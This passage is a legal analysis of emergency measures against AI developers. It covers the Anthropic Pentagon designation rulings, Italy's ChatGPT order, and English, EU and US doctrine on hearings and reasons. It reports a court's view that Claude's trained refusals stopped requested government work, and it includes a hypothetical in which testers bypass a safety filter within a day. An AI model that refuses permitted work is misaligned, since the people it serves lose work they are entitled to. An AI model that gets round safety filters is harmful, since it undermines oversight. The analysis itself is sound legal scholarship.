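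On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges found the meaning of urgency under that law a novel and difficult question and left it for later. They decided on interim relief by weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*) against having a court manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. They agreed to hear the case quickly, with argument on 19 May. For the next few months, a judge's order blocked one designation of Anthropic while another remained in force.

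### The California judgment

On 27 August Judge Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it due process.

On due process, she found that the government had deprived Anthropic of a protected interest by labelling an American company an adversary and removing its right to compete for federal work. Anthropic estimated that this would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Applying *Mathews*, she thought the risk of a mistake was high because the memorandum rested on a misunderstanding the company could have cleared up. Anthropic had submitted evidence that it could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. A new version of Claude was a separate model, which the Pentagon tested before use. By the end of the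 case, the government did not dispute any of this and argued instead that Anthropic might hide a weakness in a future model.

That change of argument largely explains why the judge found no urgency. The Pentagon controlled when it would deploy any future model, so it had time to hear the company before deciding. It could not claim that secrecy had prevented a hearing, because it had filed the whole record publicly in court. The judge accepted that designations under section 3252 will often come without warning, and that this will often be constitutional because the target is a foreign adversary or the danger is immediate. But she held that the government cannot skip notice to a domestic company that depends on federal contracts just by invoking national security.

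The judge also had to decide whether a social media post could be a "final agency action", which the Administrative Procedure Act requires for review. Hegseth's post banned commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government admitted that no statute authorized the ban and argued that the judge should therefore not read the post literally. She replied that this argument would let an agency avoid review by exceeding its powers. She held that the ban was a final action because the head of the department had announced a settled decision with immediate effect, and contractors who ignored it risked losing military work.

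She called it "a close call" whether the rest of the post, in which Hegseth directed officials to designate the company, was final by itself. She did not decide the question because she found the designation unlawful either way. Even so, ministers and agency heads now have reason to be careful about announcing a measure on social media before officials have prepared it. If the announcement tells people to do something at once, a court may treat it as the decision.

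She directed most of her criticism of the government's reasons at the four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation. Michael wrote it one working day after Hegseth had announced the result. Neither he nor anyone else in the record considered a less intrusive measure, such as ending the contract. Pentagon rules also required the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence, not from the official negotiating with the company. The judge concluded that the government had assembled its reasons to support a decision it had already made. English and American law differ on the general duty to give reasons in ways that matter when the evidence is secret.

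Judge Lin cancelled the designation and prohibited agencies from carrying out the President's instruction. In *Hesai*, the court had left a listing in place while the Pentagon corrected its procedure, but it had found only procedural errors. Judge Lin had also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, so a better procedure would not have saved the designation. She again allowed the Pentagon to stop buying from Anthropic.

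### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They held that, under the broader wording of section 4713, a supplier can "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use without any bad motive, and that Anthropic did so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority said it did not doubt the company's intentions but thought they were irrelevant under this statute.

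The majority found ample evidence of a risk. Claude's restrictions had already stopped it from doing some work government users requested, and the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform when needed. Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch did not remove the risk, because the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and the company would shape each one by training it. The majority thought Hegseth was entitled to make "a clean break" instead of examining every use of the model by every major contractor.

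The majority held that any breach of the statute's notice rule was harmless because Anthropic had been able to challenge the designation afterwards. On 19 March, about two weeks after its first letter, the Pentagon sent the company a supplementary notice with the supporting documents. Anthropic replied, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to reconsider. Bot Mutiny quotes the court's conclusion that a company that had "already mounted a failed challenge" could no longer show that the lack of an earlier one had harmed it. The constitutional claim failed because the need to act quickly allowed the Pentagon to hear the company after the designation. The First Amendment claim failed because, in the majority's view, the Pentagon had acted over a contract term and not over Anthropic's opinions on AI regulation.

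Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the definition of the risk. She thought Congress had meant the law to cover deliberate subversion by deception, not "honest and upfront enforcement" of a contract. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label. Her dissent dealt only with this issue, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case. Therefore, no judge on the panel wrote that the later hearing was inadequate.

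### Why the courts reached different results

The two rulings conflict only in part. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of section 3252, because that law requires an adversary and section 4713 does not. Judge Lin also reviewed a much wider set of measures, including a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors that no statute authorised. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion of one supplier from the Pentagon's systems.

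The two courts' views on timing are harder to reconcile. Anthropic could ask for reconsideration under both designations. Judge Lin held that the government first had to prove a reason for hearing the company late, and had not done so. The D.C. Circuit gave much more weight to the Pentagon's own judgement that it had to move quickly.

Both sides have a reasonable argument about urgency. In a brief that Law&Crime quoted, Anthropic pointed out that Hegseth had called the matter urgent while ordering the military to keep using Claude for up to six months. If the Pentagon could rely on the model until the autumn, it seems it could also have waited a week for the company's reply. But a careful department that depended on a supplier it no longer trusted would also order a phase-out, because stopping overnight could endanger operations, and any delay in starting would prolong the dependence. That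 justifies starting promptly, but it does not fully explain why the Pentagon could not have sent the company its documents with the ultimatum on 24 February.

The finding of harmless error is the weaker part of the D.C. Circuit's reasoning. In *Hesai* the same court had refused to assume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. Anthropic's position was different because it had since made its case and lost, but it had done so before the official who told the public in February that the decision was final. People may find it hard to change a position they have taken publicly, which is the main reason for holding a hearing first. The harmless error rule could also encourage agencies to act first and then hold a hearing that nobody expects to change the outcome.

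Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported its argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the Secretary had skipped the notice Congress required. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in the government's favour, but that is a small number, and full courts rarely agree to rehear cases. Until the court decides, the section 4713 designation stands and the panel's opinion is the law in the D.C. Circuit.

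### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The best-known emergency measure against an AI company in Europe came from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante's president signed the order alone under an urgent procedure, and the full board then ratified it. The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. A recent leak had also exposed some users' details.

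OpenAI had no hearing before the order but had 20 days afterward to say what it would do. It blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately. Officials and executives met by video within a week, and on 11 April the authority published a list of conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI met enough of them to restore the service on 28 April, about four weeks after the order.

The case for skipping a hearing was not especially strong. ChatGPT had been available for four months, and most of the problems the authority identified had existed from the start, so a few days' notice would probably have done little extra harm. But officials did hold a real hearing afterwards, in which they negotiated and changed their position. OpenAI could also reverse the damage by switching the service back on.

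In December 2024, after a full investigation, the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a public information campaign. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The annulment was a serious defeat for the regulator, but the case was about the fine and did not decide whether the authority should have heard OpenAI before its emergency order.

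The EU has since put a minimum response period into law. The AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models the same procedural rights as companies facing action under EU product-safety rules. Authorities must normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before they decide. If the matter is too urgent for that, they must hear the company as soon as possible after deciding and promptly review the decision.

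### What notice is possible in ten days

In the ten-day example, the minister's second option is to order the developer to wait. The normal European period of ten working days would end after the release. English law sets no fixed period, but *Bank Mellat* suggests that the minister would have to hear the developer first, because only one company needs to be contacted, the order would burden it heavily, and the case against it is a factual claim about its own product.

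The developer can also answer faster than a bank under suspicion or a trade association studying new regulations. It has the model, the engineers who built it and probably its own test results. A realistic timetable might be:

- day 1: officials send the developer the proposed order, the testers' findings and the reasons for the 60-day delay;
- days 2 to 4: the developer repeats the tests and its engineers meet the testers;
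- day 5: the developer replies in writing, and proposes any safeguards that it thinks would make a delay unnecessary;
- days 6 and 7: officials who did not carry out the tests advise the minister on the reply;
- day 8: the minister decides and tells the developer why.

This leaves two spare days. The developer would not need a formal oral hearing, and the testers could hold back the same sensitive details as in a consultation. The minister should not announce the order before day 8. A public statement on day 1 that the release would not go ahead would resemble Hegseth's post and give the developer good evidence that the hearing was a formality.

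The strongest reason to give less notice is that the developer might release the model early, as a suspect might move money before a freeze. An early release would do limited damage if customers use the model through the company's own servers, because the company can withdraw it, but nobody can recall copies of published weights. The minister could first ask for a written undertaking not to release the model while the talks continue. If the developer refused, an order lasting about a week, with a hearing during that week, would be much easier to defend than an immediate 60-day order.

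The minister might also try to avoid the duty by drafting the order as regulations for all developers, with a threshold that only this model meets. That would be a poor plan after *Bank Mellat*, where the Supreme Court asked whom the Treasury's order was aimed at even though it was legislation that applied to the whole financial sector.

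## The duty to give reasons when the evidence is uncertain or secret

English law does not always require a minister to tell a developer why it must delay its model. Public bodies have no general common-law duty to explain their decisions, and must do so only if a statute, a promise or fairness requires it. AI measures are harder to explain than most, because testers may be unsure what their results mean and may have good grounds for keeping them secret.

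### When fairness requires reasons

The leading case is *Doody* (1994), about prisoners serving life sentences for murder. The Home Secretary decided how many years each had to serve as punishment before the Parole Board could consider release. Judges recommended a term, but in sample periods during the 1980s he set a longer one than the trial judge had advised in 30 to 60 per cent of cases. He did not tell the prisoners why he disagreed.

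In the House of Lords, Lord Mustill accepted that there was no general duty to give reasons but held that fairness required them here. He reasoned that the length of the term was the most important thing in the prisoner's life, and that other prisoners heard a judge explain their sentences. A prisoner could also ask a court to review the Home Secretary's decision, but without the reasons he had almost no way to find a legal error in it.

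The point about judicial review applies well to an AI developer. If the minister says only that a model is dangerous, the developer cannot tell whether officials misread a test or relied on a rumour. The point about the prisoner's life applies less well, because 60 days of lost sales is a far smaller loss than years of a prisoner's life.

Courts have been slower to require reasons for expert judgements. In another 1994 case, the High Court held that a funding council did not have to explain the low research rating it had given a dental institute, because the rating was a matter of academic judgement. A minister might argue that government testers' verdicts on AI models are also expert judgements that need no explanation. But testers can usually report what they asked a model to do and how often it succeeded, whereas a panel of academics may struggle to break down an overall grade.

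The duty to give reasons is strongest when a decision-maker rejects expert advice. In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a council committee's approval of 521 homes in a protected landscape. Council officials had recommended 365 and warned that planting would do little to hide the buildings. The committee feared that a smaller scheme would be unviable, although the council's financial advisers disagreed, and it assumed that "effective screening" would limit the damage. It did not explain why it rejected the advice on either point.

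Environmental regulations required the council to give its main reasons, so the court could quash the permission on that basis. Lord Carnwath added that fairness would have required reasons even without the regulations, because the committee had overridden its officials on a controversial scheme that departed from national policy. The reasons could have been short, but they had to address the main points in dispute and leave no "genuine as opposed to forensic doubt" about what the committee had decided and why.

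Under this approach, a minister who accepts the testers' advice can often rely on their report as the explanation, but a minister who delays a model the testers considered safe would have to explain the disagreement.

The public has a weaker claim to reasons than the company affected. In *R (Hasan) v Secretary of State for Trade & Industry* (2008), a Palestinian farmer whose trees Israeli forces had destroyed argued that the British government should publish its reasons for licensing exports of military equipment to Israel and 19 other countries. The Court of Appeal refused to create such a duty. Companies refused a licence already had a right to written reasons, and a parliamentary committee could question the government about the licences it granted and receive sensitive information in closed session. A campaign group asking why ministers had allowed a model's release would face the same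 objection, though its case would be somewhat stronger if no committee could see the evidence.

Where there is no general duty to give reasons, a government promise to give them can create one. In 2001 a minister, Lord Falconer, told Parliament that the government would give reasons whenever it declined to "call in" a planning application (take the decision away from the local council). In 2014 officials quietly changed the department's standard letter and the reasons stopped. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Appeal rules ministers must give reasons for planning call-in decisions*, this happened after a minister had given plainly mistaken reasons in another case and someone in the department decided it would be more prudent to give none.

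The campaign group Save Britain's Heritage challenged the department's unexplained refusal to call in the "Paddington Cube", a large west London development. In *Save Britain's Heritage* (2018), Lord Justice Coulson held that a 2001 promise to give reasons for such refusals still bound the minister because nobody had publicly withdrawn it. He said that letting an unadvertised change of practice end a ministerial promise would be "a recipe for administrative chaos". He did not think fairness alone required reasons on these facts, so the group won only because of the promise. A government that promised to explain every decision to delay an AI model would be bound in the same way.

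### Explaining a decision and having grounds for it

The duty to give reasons concerns what a public body tells people. A minister who has excellent grounds for delaying a model but keeps them secret has failed to give reasons. If the minister publishes a clear explanation that makes no sense, the decision is irrational. If the explanation makes sense but depends on a fact that nobody checked, the minister has failed to make enough inquiry. Claimants often allege all three faults together, but judges apply a different test to each.

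Courts review the rationality of some decisions more strictly than others. *Substantive Principles of Administrative Law* (Singh, 2026) describes reasonableness as a flexible standard that can be as demanding as proportionality, the stricter test that courts use in human rights cases. Review tends to be lighter when security is involved. In Prince Harry's failed challenge to the loss of his automatic police protection, the Court of Appeal asked whether officials had a good reason to skip their usual risk analysis, and it gave great weight to protection specialists' view that the analysis would have added nothing useful (Laird, *Public Law Case Update Q2 2025*).

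The duty to make enough inquiry comes from a dispute over grammar schools. In 1976 the Labour government's Education Secretary ordered the newly elected Conservative council in Tameside, near Manchester, to carry out its predecessor's plan to end academic selection. He could do this only if he was satisfied that the council was acting unreasonably, and he thought it could not select pupils fairly in the few weeks left before the school year.

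In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council*, the House of Lords ruled against the minister because the facts did not support his conclusion. Lord Wilberforce said that the minister alone evaluates the facts, but that a court must check whether they exist. Lord Diplock added that a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it.

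The test is generous to government. Tomlinson, Meers and Somers-Joce (2023) explain in *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* that a judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The public body also chooses how to investigate. But the paper lists several successful claims, including one against Birmingham council, which had used compulsory purchase powers to take over a woman's property without inspecting the inside.

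A minister facing a disputed AI test would therefore not have to commission tests from a second laboratory. But it would be hard to defend not asking how confident the testers were, whether anyone had checked their work or why the developer's own results differed. The minister also needs time to read the answers. Lord Carnwath said in *Dover* that the duty includes allowing enough time to understand the information, and he doubted that the councillors could properly have weighed a 135-page report that reached them a few days before an evening meeting.

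One shortcut can produce several of these faults. In a 2025 case that Laird describes, the Home Office revoked a petrol station's licence to employ skilled migrants because it suspected that a job given to the director's brother-in-law was not genuine. It had not asked the company for its side of the story, so its decision rested on incomplete information. It also did not explain why it thought the job was a sham.

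If the company sues, the minister will have to explain the decision to the judge in any event. In *Regina v Civil Service Appeal Board, Ex parte Cunningham* (1991), Lord Donaldson distinguished this from the duty to explain a decision to the person affected. A court can quash a decision solely because the minister breached the duty to that person. If the minister gives the court no explanation, the judge may draw unfavourable inferences. English judges accept later evidence that clarifies the original reasons but, since the *Ermakov* housing case of 1996, have been wary of evidence that replaces them.

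### Systems that require reasons

By contrast, Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires every EU legal act to state the reasons behind it. The explanation must be clear enough for those affected to understand the decision and for the court to review it. The detail required depends on the act. For general legislation, the institutions need only describe the situation and their aims, which they do in numbered opening paragraphs called recitals (the AI Act has 180). A decision against one company needs specific reasons, and the institution cannot normally supply them for the first time in court.

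American law reaches a similar result through the arbitrary and capricious test. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed the road safety agency's 1981 decision to cancel a rule that would have required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had cancelled the rule because manufacturers planned to comply by fitting belts that passengers could detach, and it no longer believed that the rule would save many lives. The Court held that the agency had failed to explain why it did not simply require airbags.

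The agency had also argued that nobody knew how many people would leave the belts attached. The Court accepted that agencies must often act on incomplete evidence, but held that an agency cannot justify a decision merely by citing "substantial uncertainty". It has to explain what is uncertain, what it could reasonably find out and why the remaining doubt supports its choice.

American courts judge an agency on the reasons it gave when it acted, not on better ones its lawyers come up with later. This mattered in the Anthropic case because the Pentagon official wrote his memorandum after the Secretary had announced the result. An English minister who had good reasons but did not record them still has some chance of proving them through witness statements and emails, whereas an American agency would usually have to make the decision again.

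### How much evidence a precaution needs

A government that waits for proof that an AI model can cause a disaster may not get it until the disaster happens. European judges considered a similar problem in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Pfizer made virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. In December 1998 the Council of the EU withdrew its approval because resistant bacteria might pass from animals to people and make related human medicines useless. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that the evidence did not show an immediate risk to public health.

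The court now called the EU's General Court upheld the ban. It held that the institutions could act before they fully knew whether a risk was real and how serious it was, but could not rely on a purely hypothetical risk. They had to obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed. They could reject their experts' conclusion only if they gave reasons of a comparable scientific standard. The Council met this test partly by using the committee's own analysis of how resistance might spread.

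The manufacturer Alpharma brought a companion case about another feed antibiotic, on which the institutions had not consulted the committee. The court allowed this but said that the institutions could skip expert advice only in exceptional circumstances and with other guarantees of scientific objectivity. On the same reasoning, AI policymakers should not treat a minister's alarm as a substitute for a test.

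A risk, unlike a hypothesis, is supported by some evidence of how the harm would happen. A test in which a model writes working code that disables simulated power-grid equipment provides that evidence, even though nobody has used the model to attack a real grid. An argument that more capable models are generally more dangerous does not by itself justify delaying a particular model.

In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule that told licensing boards to assume nuclear waste in permanent storage would release no harmful radiation. No permanent store existed, so nobody could check the prediction, and environmental groups called it unrealistic. The Court said that a reviewing court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

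The Court decided *Baltimore Gas* eighteen days before *State Farm*. The two rulings are consistent because the nuclear commission had discussed the uncertainty openly and had offset its optimistic assumption with pessimistic ones elsewhere in its calculations, while the road safety agency had ignored an obvious alternative. In 2024 the Court stopped deferring to agencies on the meaning of statutes, but that ruling did not concern scientific predictions.

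Judges also defer only to the prediction. They will rarely second-guess a forecast about whether a model with certain abilities would make a successful attack on the grid more likely, but they can more easily check whether the testers ran the model that the developer plans to release or an earlier version without its safeguards.

### A rule based on computing power

The easiest AI rule to write quickly is one that applies above a threshold of computing power, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used a threshold ten times higher for its reporting requirements.

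Regulators like training compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins and report it without revealing anything dangerous. But it doesn't measure what the model can do. Better training methods produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and a small model can learn from the answers of a large one. Some models also perform better when they use more computing power on each answer, which the training total doesn't include.

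An imperfect measure can still be lawful. In England, a minister could rationally choose a simple threshold over a more accurate test that would take months to design. The minister would still need evidence that the threshold roughly separates the models of concern from the rest, and would have to consider whether any model below it had the same dangerous ability. An American agency would have to explain why it chose that number and why it did not use capability tests, which are as obvious an alternative as airbags were in *State Farm*.

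The AI Act's recitals describe training computation, on which its threshold is based, as only an approximation of what a model can do. To address this weakness, the Act lets a developer try to show that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and lets the Commission designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. The rule is easier to defend because of these features and because crossing the threshold leads mainly to duties to notify, test and report.

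A rule that halted the release of every model above the threshold would need stronger evidence, because it would impose a much heavier burden based on the same rough measure. It would be especially hard to justify if ministers had found the danger by testing one model's hacking ability. That finding might be a good reason to test other models for the same ability, but it would not show how many operations it takes to produce that ability.

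### An order based on a secret test

A confidential evaluation contains several kinds of secret, and the government does not need to keep all of them from the same people.

| Secret | Who should not see it | What the reasons can still contain |
|---|---|---|
| Working attack code | The public; the developer already has the model that wrote it | The type of attack and how often it succeeded |
| The developer's trade secrets | Competitors and the public | A full account, sent to the developer alone |
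| Test questions that officials want to reuse | Developers, which could train models to pass them | The skills tested and how the testers scored them |
| Intelligence about hostile states | Anyone without security clearance | The fact that officials relied on intelligence, and perhaps its general subject |

The simplest solution is to summarise the secret evidence. Under *Doody*, a person facing an adverse decision must usually be told the gist of the case against them, though not necessarily shown the documents. The prisoners in that case were entitled to the substance of the judges' advice without seeing the confidential memoranda.

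A summary of a technical finding has to include enough of the method for the company to spot a mistake. In *Bushell* (1980), objectors to a motorway wanted to question officials about the government's traffic forecasts. Administrative Law Matters' *Administrative Law Values IV* recounts that Lord Diplock accepted that objectors should have enough information to challenge the facts the government relied on. But the House of Lords held that the inquiry did not have to let them cross-examine officials on the forecasting method. A developer could similarly expect to learn what the testers did without having a right to question them.

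Commercial secrecy is a weaker excuse than national security. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over their use of facial recognition cameras. The force had not properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, partly because the manufacturer would not disclose its training data. The court found the manufacturer's position understandable, but held that the police still had their own legal duty to investigate. A minister who relied on a private company's secret evaluation of a competitor's model could face the same criticism.

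If a summary is not enough and the company sues, the judge can limit who sees the evidence. For trade secrets, English courts often use a confidentiality ring, in which named lawyers and experts promise not to share the documents, even with their own client. For national security, the government can ask for a closed material procedure under the Justice and Security Act 2013. The judge then considers the secret evidence without the company or its lawyers present. A special advocate, a barrister with security clearance, sees the evidence and argues for the company's interests, but normally cannot discuss it with the company afterwards.

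This arrangement would be particularly damaging in a dispute over an AI test. The engineers who built the model would be the most likely to notice that testers had used the wrong settings, but they would be excluded from the hearing. The special advocate could ask sensible questions but might not recognise a bad answer. The company could lose without learning why, and would then not know what to change before its next release.

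Courts have tried to limit this harm. In 2015, in later litigation by Bank Mellat, the Court of Appeal held that the Treasury had to disclose enough of its case for the bank to give its special advocates effective instructions. In the 2013 *Kadi* sanctions case, the EU's Court of Justice similarly required at least a summary of the reasons and checked for itself whether secrecy was justified. American judges may read classified evidence alone, usually without a special advocate.

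Governments do not always need the secret evidence they ask courts to consider. The UK Supreme Court held its first closed hearing in the Bank Mellat case in 2013, over the objections of several of its judges, and then found that the closed material made no difference to the result. When TikTok challenged the American law requiring its sale, the government offered the US Supreme Court classified evidence, but the Court upheld the law in January 2025 without considering that evidence. Ministers have good reason to prepare an open case that is sufficient on its own and to use secret material only as support.

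### Two explanations for the same delay

In the ten-day example, suppose the minister orders the developer to wait 60 days. This explanation would probably not survive a challenge:

> The Secretary of State has received credible information that the model presents an unacceptable risk to national security. She has considered all relevant matters and concluded that a 60-day delay is necessary and proportionate. She cannot provide further information for security reasons.

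This gives the developer nothing to dispute. "Unacceptable risk" might refer to the grid, to biological weapons or to a foreign customer. Nothing in the paragraph connects the danger to the length of the delay, and "all relevant matters" does not show whether the minister considered the safeguards the developer had proposed. A court might still uphold the order if closed evidence showed a sound basis for it, but the minister would be relying on that evidence to make up for an inadequate explanation.

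An explanation with a better chance might read as follows, with invented results:

> Government testers asked the model to disable a simulated copy of widely used power-grid software. It succeeded in 11 of 40 attempts, and the best model already on sale succeeded in none. The testers do not know how often it would succeed against a live grid, which has further defences, but they think it would substantially help moderately skilled attackers. The developer proposed a filter to block such requests, but the testers got past it within a day. We considered a release limited to approved customers, but the developer could not put the necessary checks in place before its launch date. Grid operators need about 60 days to install a repair. We will lift the order sooner if they finish early or if the developer produces a filter that withstands testing. We have sent the developer a confidential annex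 describing the tests.

This explanation gives a specific finding and a comparison showing what the model adds to existing dangers. The minister admits what the testers do not know and explains the decision to act anyway, relying on a demonstrated ability rather than a hypothesis. The minister also answers the developer's best argument, whereas the Dover councillors did not answer their officials' warning about screening. The 60 days are tied to a repair already under way.

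The explanation also gives the developer something to challenge. The developer could argue that the simulation left out a standard defence, or that operators could install the repair in two weeks. The minister can accept that risk, because a judge who understands the reasoning is more likely to defer to the forecast. The officials would need to draft most of the explanation before day 8. If they could not write the part about the filter or the 60 days, the minister would know that the decision was not ready.

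## When urgency or national security excuses a missing step

A minister who has skipped a consultation or hearing will usually plead urgency, national security or both. The urgency argument is that the harm would have arrived before the process ended. The security argument is mainly that the process itself would have done harm, by revealing a secret or warning the people the government wanted to stop.

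Urgency and secrecy are separate problems, and a measure can involve one without the other. An order to recall contaminated food, for example, can be urgent without involving any secret. A government that is short of time can hold a quicker process, or act at once and hear people afterwards. A government with a secret must protect it however long the process takes, but the secret does not justify failing to consult people about everything else. An AI model that can attack infrastructure may raise both problems, and officials who cite "urgent security reasons" without separating them will have trouble defending either claim.

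### The union ban at GCHQ

The GCHQ case, *Council of Civil Service Unions v Minister for the Civil Service* (1984), is the leading English authority on when national security excuses a missing step. It is also the case in which Lord Diplock set out his three grounds of review. GCHQ gathers intelligence from intercepted communications. Its staff had been free to join national trade unions since 1947, and managers had consistently consulted the unions before making important changes to working conditions. On 22 December 1983 Margaret Thatcher, who was both Prime Minister and minister for the civil service, gave an oral instruction that staff could belong only to a departmental association approved by GCHQ's director. Nobody had consulted the unions, and Lord Fraser recounted in the House of Lords that the announcement a month later took them completely by surprise.

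The ban was a response to earlier strikes. The European Commission of Human Rights, which later considered the dispute, counted seven occasions of industrial action between February 1979 and April 1981, in which over 10,000 working days were lost. A quarter of the staff joined a one-day strike in March 1981, according to the Commission's decision, which the Swedish legal website lagen.nu reproduces.

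The judges agreed that the past practice would normally have given the unions a legitimate expectation of consultation. The government answered with a sworn statement from the Cabinet Secretary, Sir Robert Armstrong, who said that consulting the unions would have risked provoking the disruption ministers wanted to prevent and would have shown the organisers where GCHQ was most vulnerable.

The House of Lords accepted this, with a limit. Lord Fraser held that whether national security outweighs fairness "is for the Government and not for the courts", because only the government has the necessary information, but that a court can still insist on evidence that security really was the reason. He relied on a 1916 case about copper carried on a ship called the *Zamora*. The government had tried to take the copper for the war effort and lost because it did not prove that it needed it.

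Sir Robert's statement met this undemanding test. The unions could not win by showing that ministers had exaggerated the risk, and Lord Scarman would have intervened only if no reasonable minister could have held the same opinion. The government lost before the trial judge and relied much more heavily on the security argument in its appeals, so the unions had some reason to suspect it was an afterthought.

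The government could hardly have pleaded urgency when it banned unions at GCHQ, since the last strike had ended more than two and a half years earlier. It won because its evidence showed that consulting the unions risked provoking more strikes. In *Bank Mellat*, the majority found no such link between consultation and harm, even though the case concerned Iran's nuclear programme. A minister who delays an AI model's release because the model can write cyberweapons is acting on national security grounds, but would need evidence that consulting the developer would itself make an attack more likely.

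### Covid and children in care

In early 2020 the Department for Education feared that sickness among social workers would leave councils unable to look after vulnerable children properly. It drafted regulations that relaxed a wide range of duties, including the timetables for social workers' visits to children in care and for reviews of their care plans (Gregory, 2021, *Article 39 Case Note*). The regulations took effect on 24 April, the day after ministers laid them before Parliament, although the convention is to wait 21 days. They were due to expire in September.

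Officials had discussed the changes informally for several weeks with councils, care providers and others who ran the system, but they did not contact the Children's Commissioner for England, whose statutory job is to promote children's rights, or the charities that speak for children in care. Article 39, a children's rights charity, went to court.

It lost at first in the High Court, although the judge accepted that the regulations had removed fundamental protections and that councils and care providers could not speak for the children, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Department for Education's coronavirus regulations did damage children's safeguards*. She thought the "extreme urgency and scale" of the department's problems excused it from consulting the Commissioner, as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Changing safeguards for children in care*.

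The Court of Appeal reversed her decision in November 2020. It accepted that the pandemic had created an urgent and very difficult problem, but held, in the passage Goudie quotes, that there had still been time for "at least a short informal consultation". The difficulty of the decisions also made it more important for the minister to hear a wide range of views. The court declared that he had acted unlawfully by failing to consult the bodies representing children in care, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Challenge upheld to Covid-19 changes to care regime for children* (2020).

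The department's claim of urgency was weaker because officials had spent weeks emailing the people who ran the system and could have added the Commissioner to those emails with almost no effort. The claim would have been stronger if they had consulted nobody and made the regulations over a weekend, although the children would have been no better protected.

Later case law has only partly reduced this awkward incentive. In *Liberty*, the fairness rules did not apply to one-sided talks with the police, but Liberty had not argued that its exclusion was conspicuously unfair. The Court of Appeal did find such unfairness in *Article 39*, where the regulations removed protections from children who could not easily speak for themselves.

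### Shortcuts that survived

Another Covid challenge failed because the emergency better justified the shortcut. In March 2020, without inviting competing bids, the Cabinet Office hired a small research company, Public First, to run focus groups on the government's public health messages. The procurement regulations of the time allowed this only as far as was strictly necessary, and only because of extreme urgency that the Cabinet Office could not have foreseen and had not caused.

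The campaign group Good Law Project sued, pointing out that the company's owners were friends of Dominic Cummings, the Prime Minister's chief adviser. In 2021 the High Court accepted that the urgency was genuine and that a contract of up to six months was justified. But it ruled against the government because officials had not considered any other company, which made the award look biased. In January 2022 the Court of Appeal disagreed about the bias, so the government won.

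In that case the Cabinet Office skipped a competition, not a consultation, so the decision is only an indirect guide to fairness. But it helps to explain why the result in *Article 39* was different. The Cabinet Office needed research within days on messages that were changing constantly, and a tender would have taken weeks. The Department for Education could have consulted those it left out in the time it was already taking.

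An older English case, *Pegasus Holdings* (1988), is a closer parallel to a dangerous AI model. The Transport Secretary suspended permission for charter flights to Britain after several of their Romanian pilots failed tests set by the British aviation authority. He did not first hear from the tour company that had booked the flights. Mr Justice Schiemann held that fairness required very little in an emergency when the suspension was only provisional.

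A developer whose model fails a government safety test is in a similar position to that tour company. But examiners know what a competent pilot should be able to do, whereas the method and meaning of an AI test are often in dispute. A hearing could do more to change the result when the test is more doubtful, so the reason for skipping the hearing is weaker.

### Good cause in the United States

The US Administrative Procedure Act explicitly lets an agency skip notice and comment when it finds, for good cause, that the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency must include the finding and its reasons in the rule itself, so its lawyers cannot add an emergency justification later.

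Of the three grounds, "impracticable" mostly concerns urgency, and "unnecessary" covers minor changes that the public would not care about. "Contrary to the public interest" resembles the disclosure argument in *GCHQ*. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit gave the example of a rule against financial manipulation, where announcing the proposal would let traders carry out the manipulation before the rule took effect.

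*Biden v. Missouri* (2022) is the most important recent decision to accept urgency as an excuse for a missing step. In November 2021 the federal health department required staff at hospitals and care homes in two public insurance programmes to be vaccinated against Covid, without taking comments first. The Supreme Court voted five to four to let the rule take effect while litigation continued. The department had found that acting before the winter flu season would prevent infections and deaths, and the majority thought this finding was specific enough to justify skipping comments.

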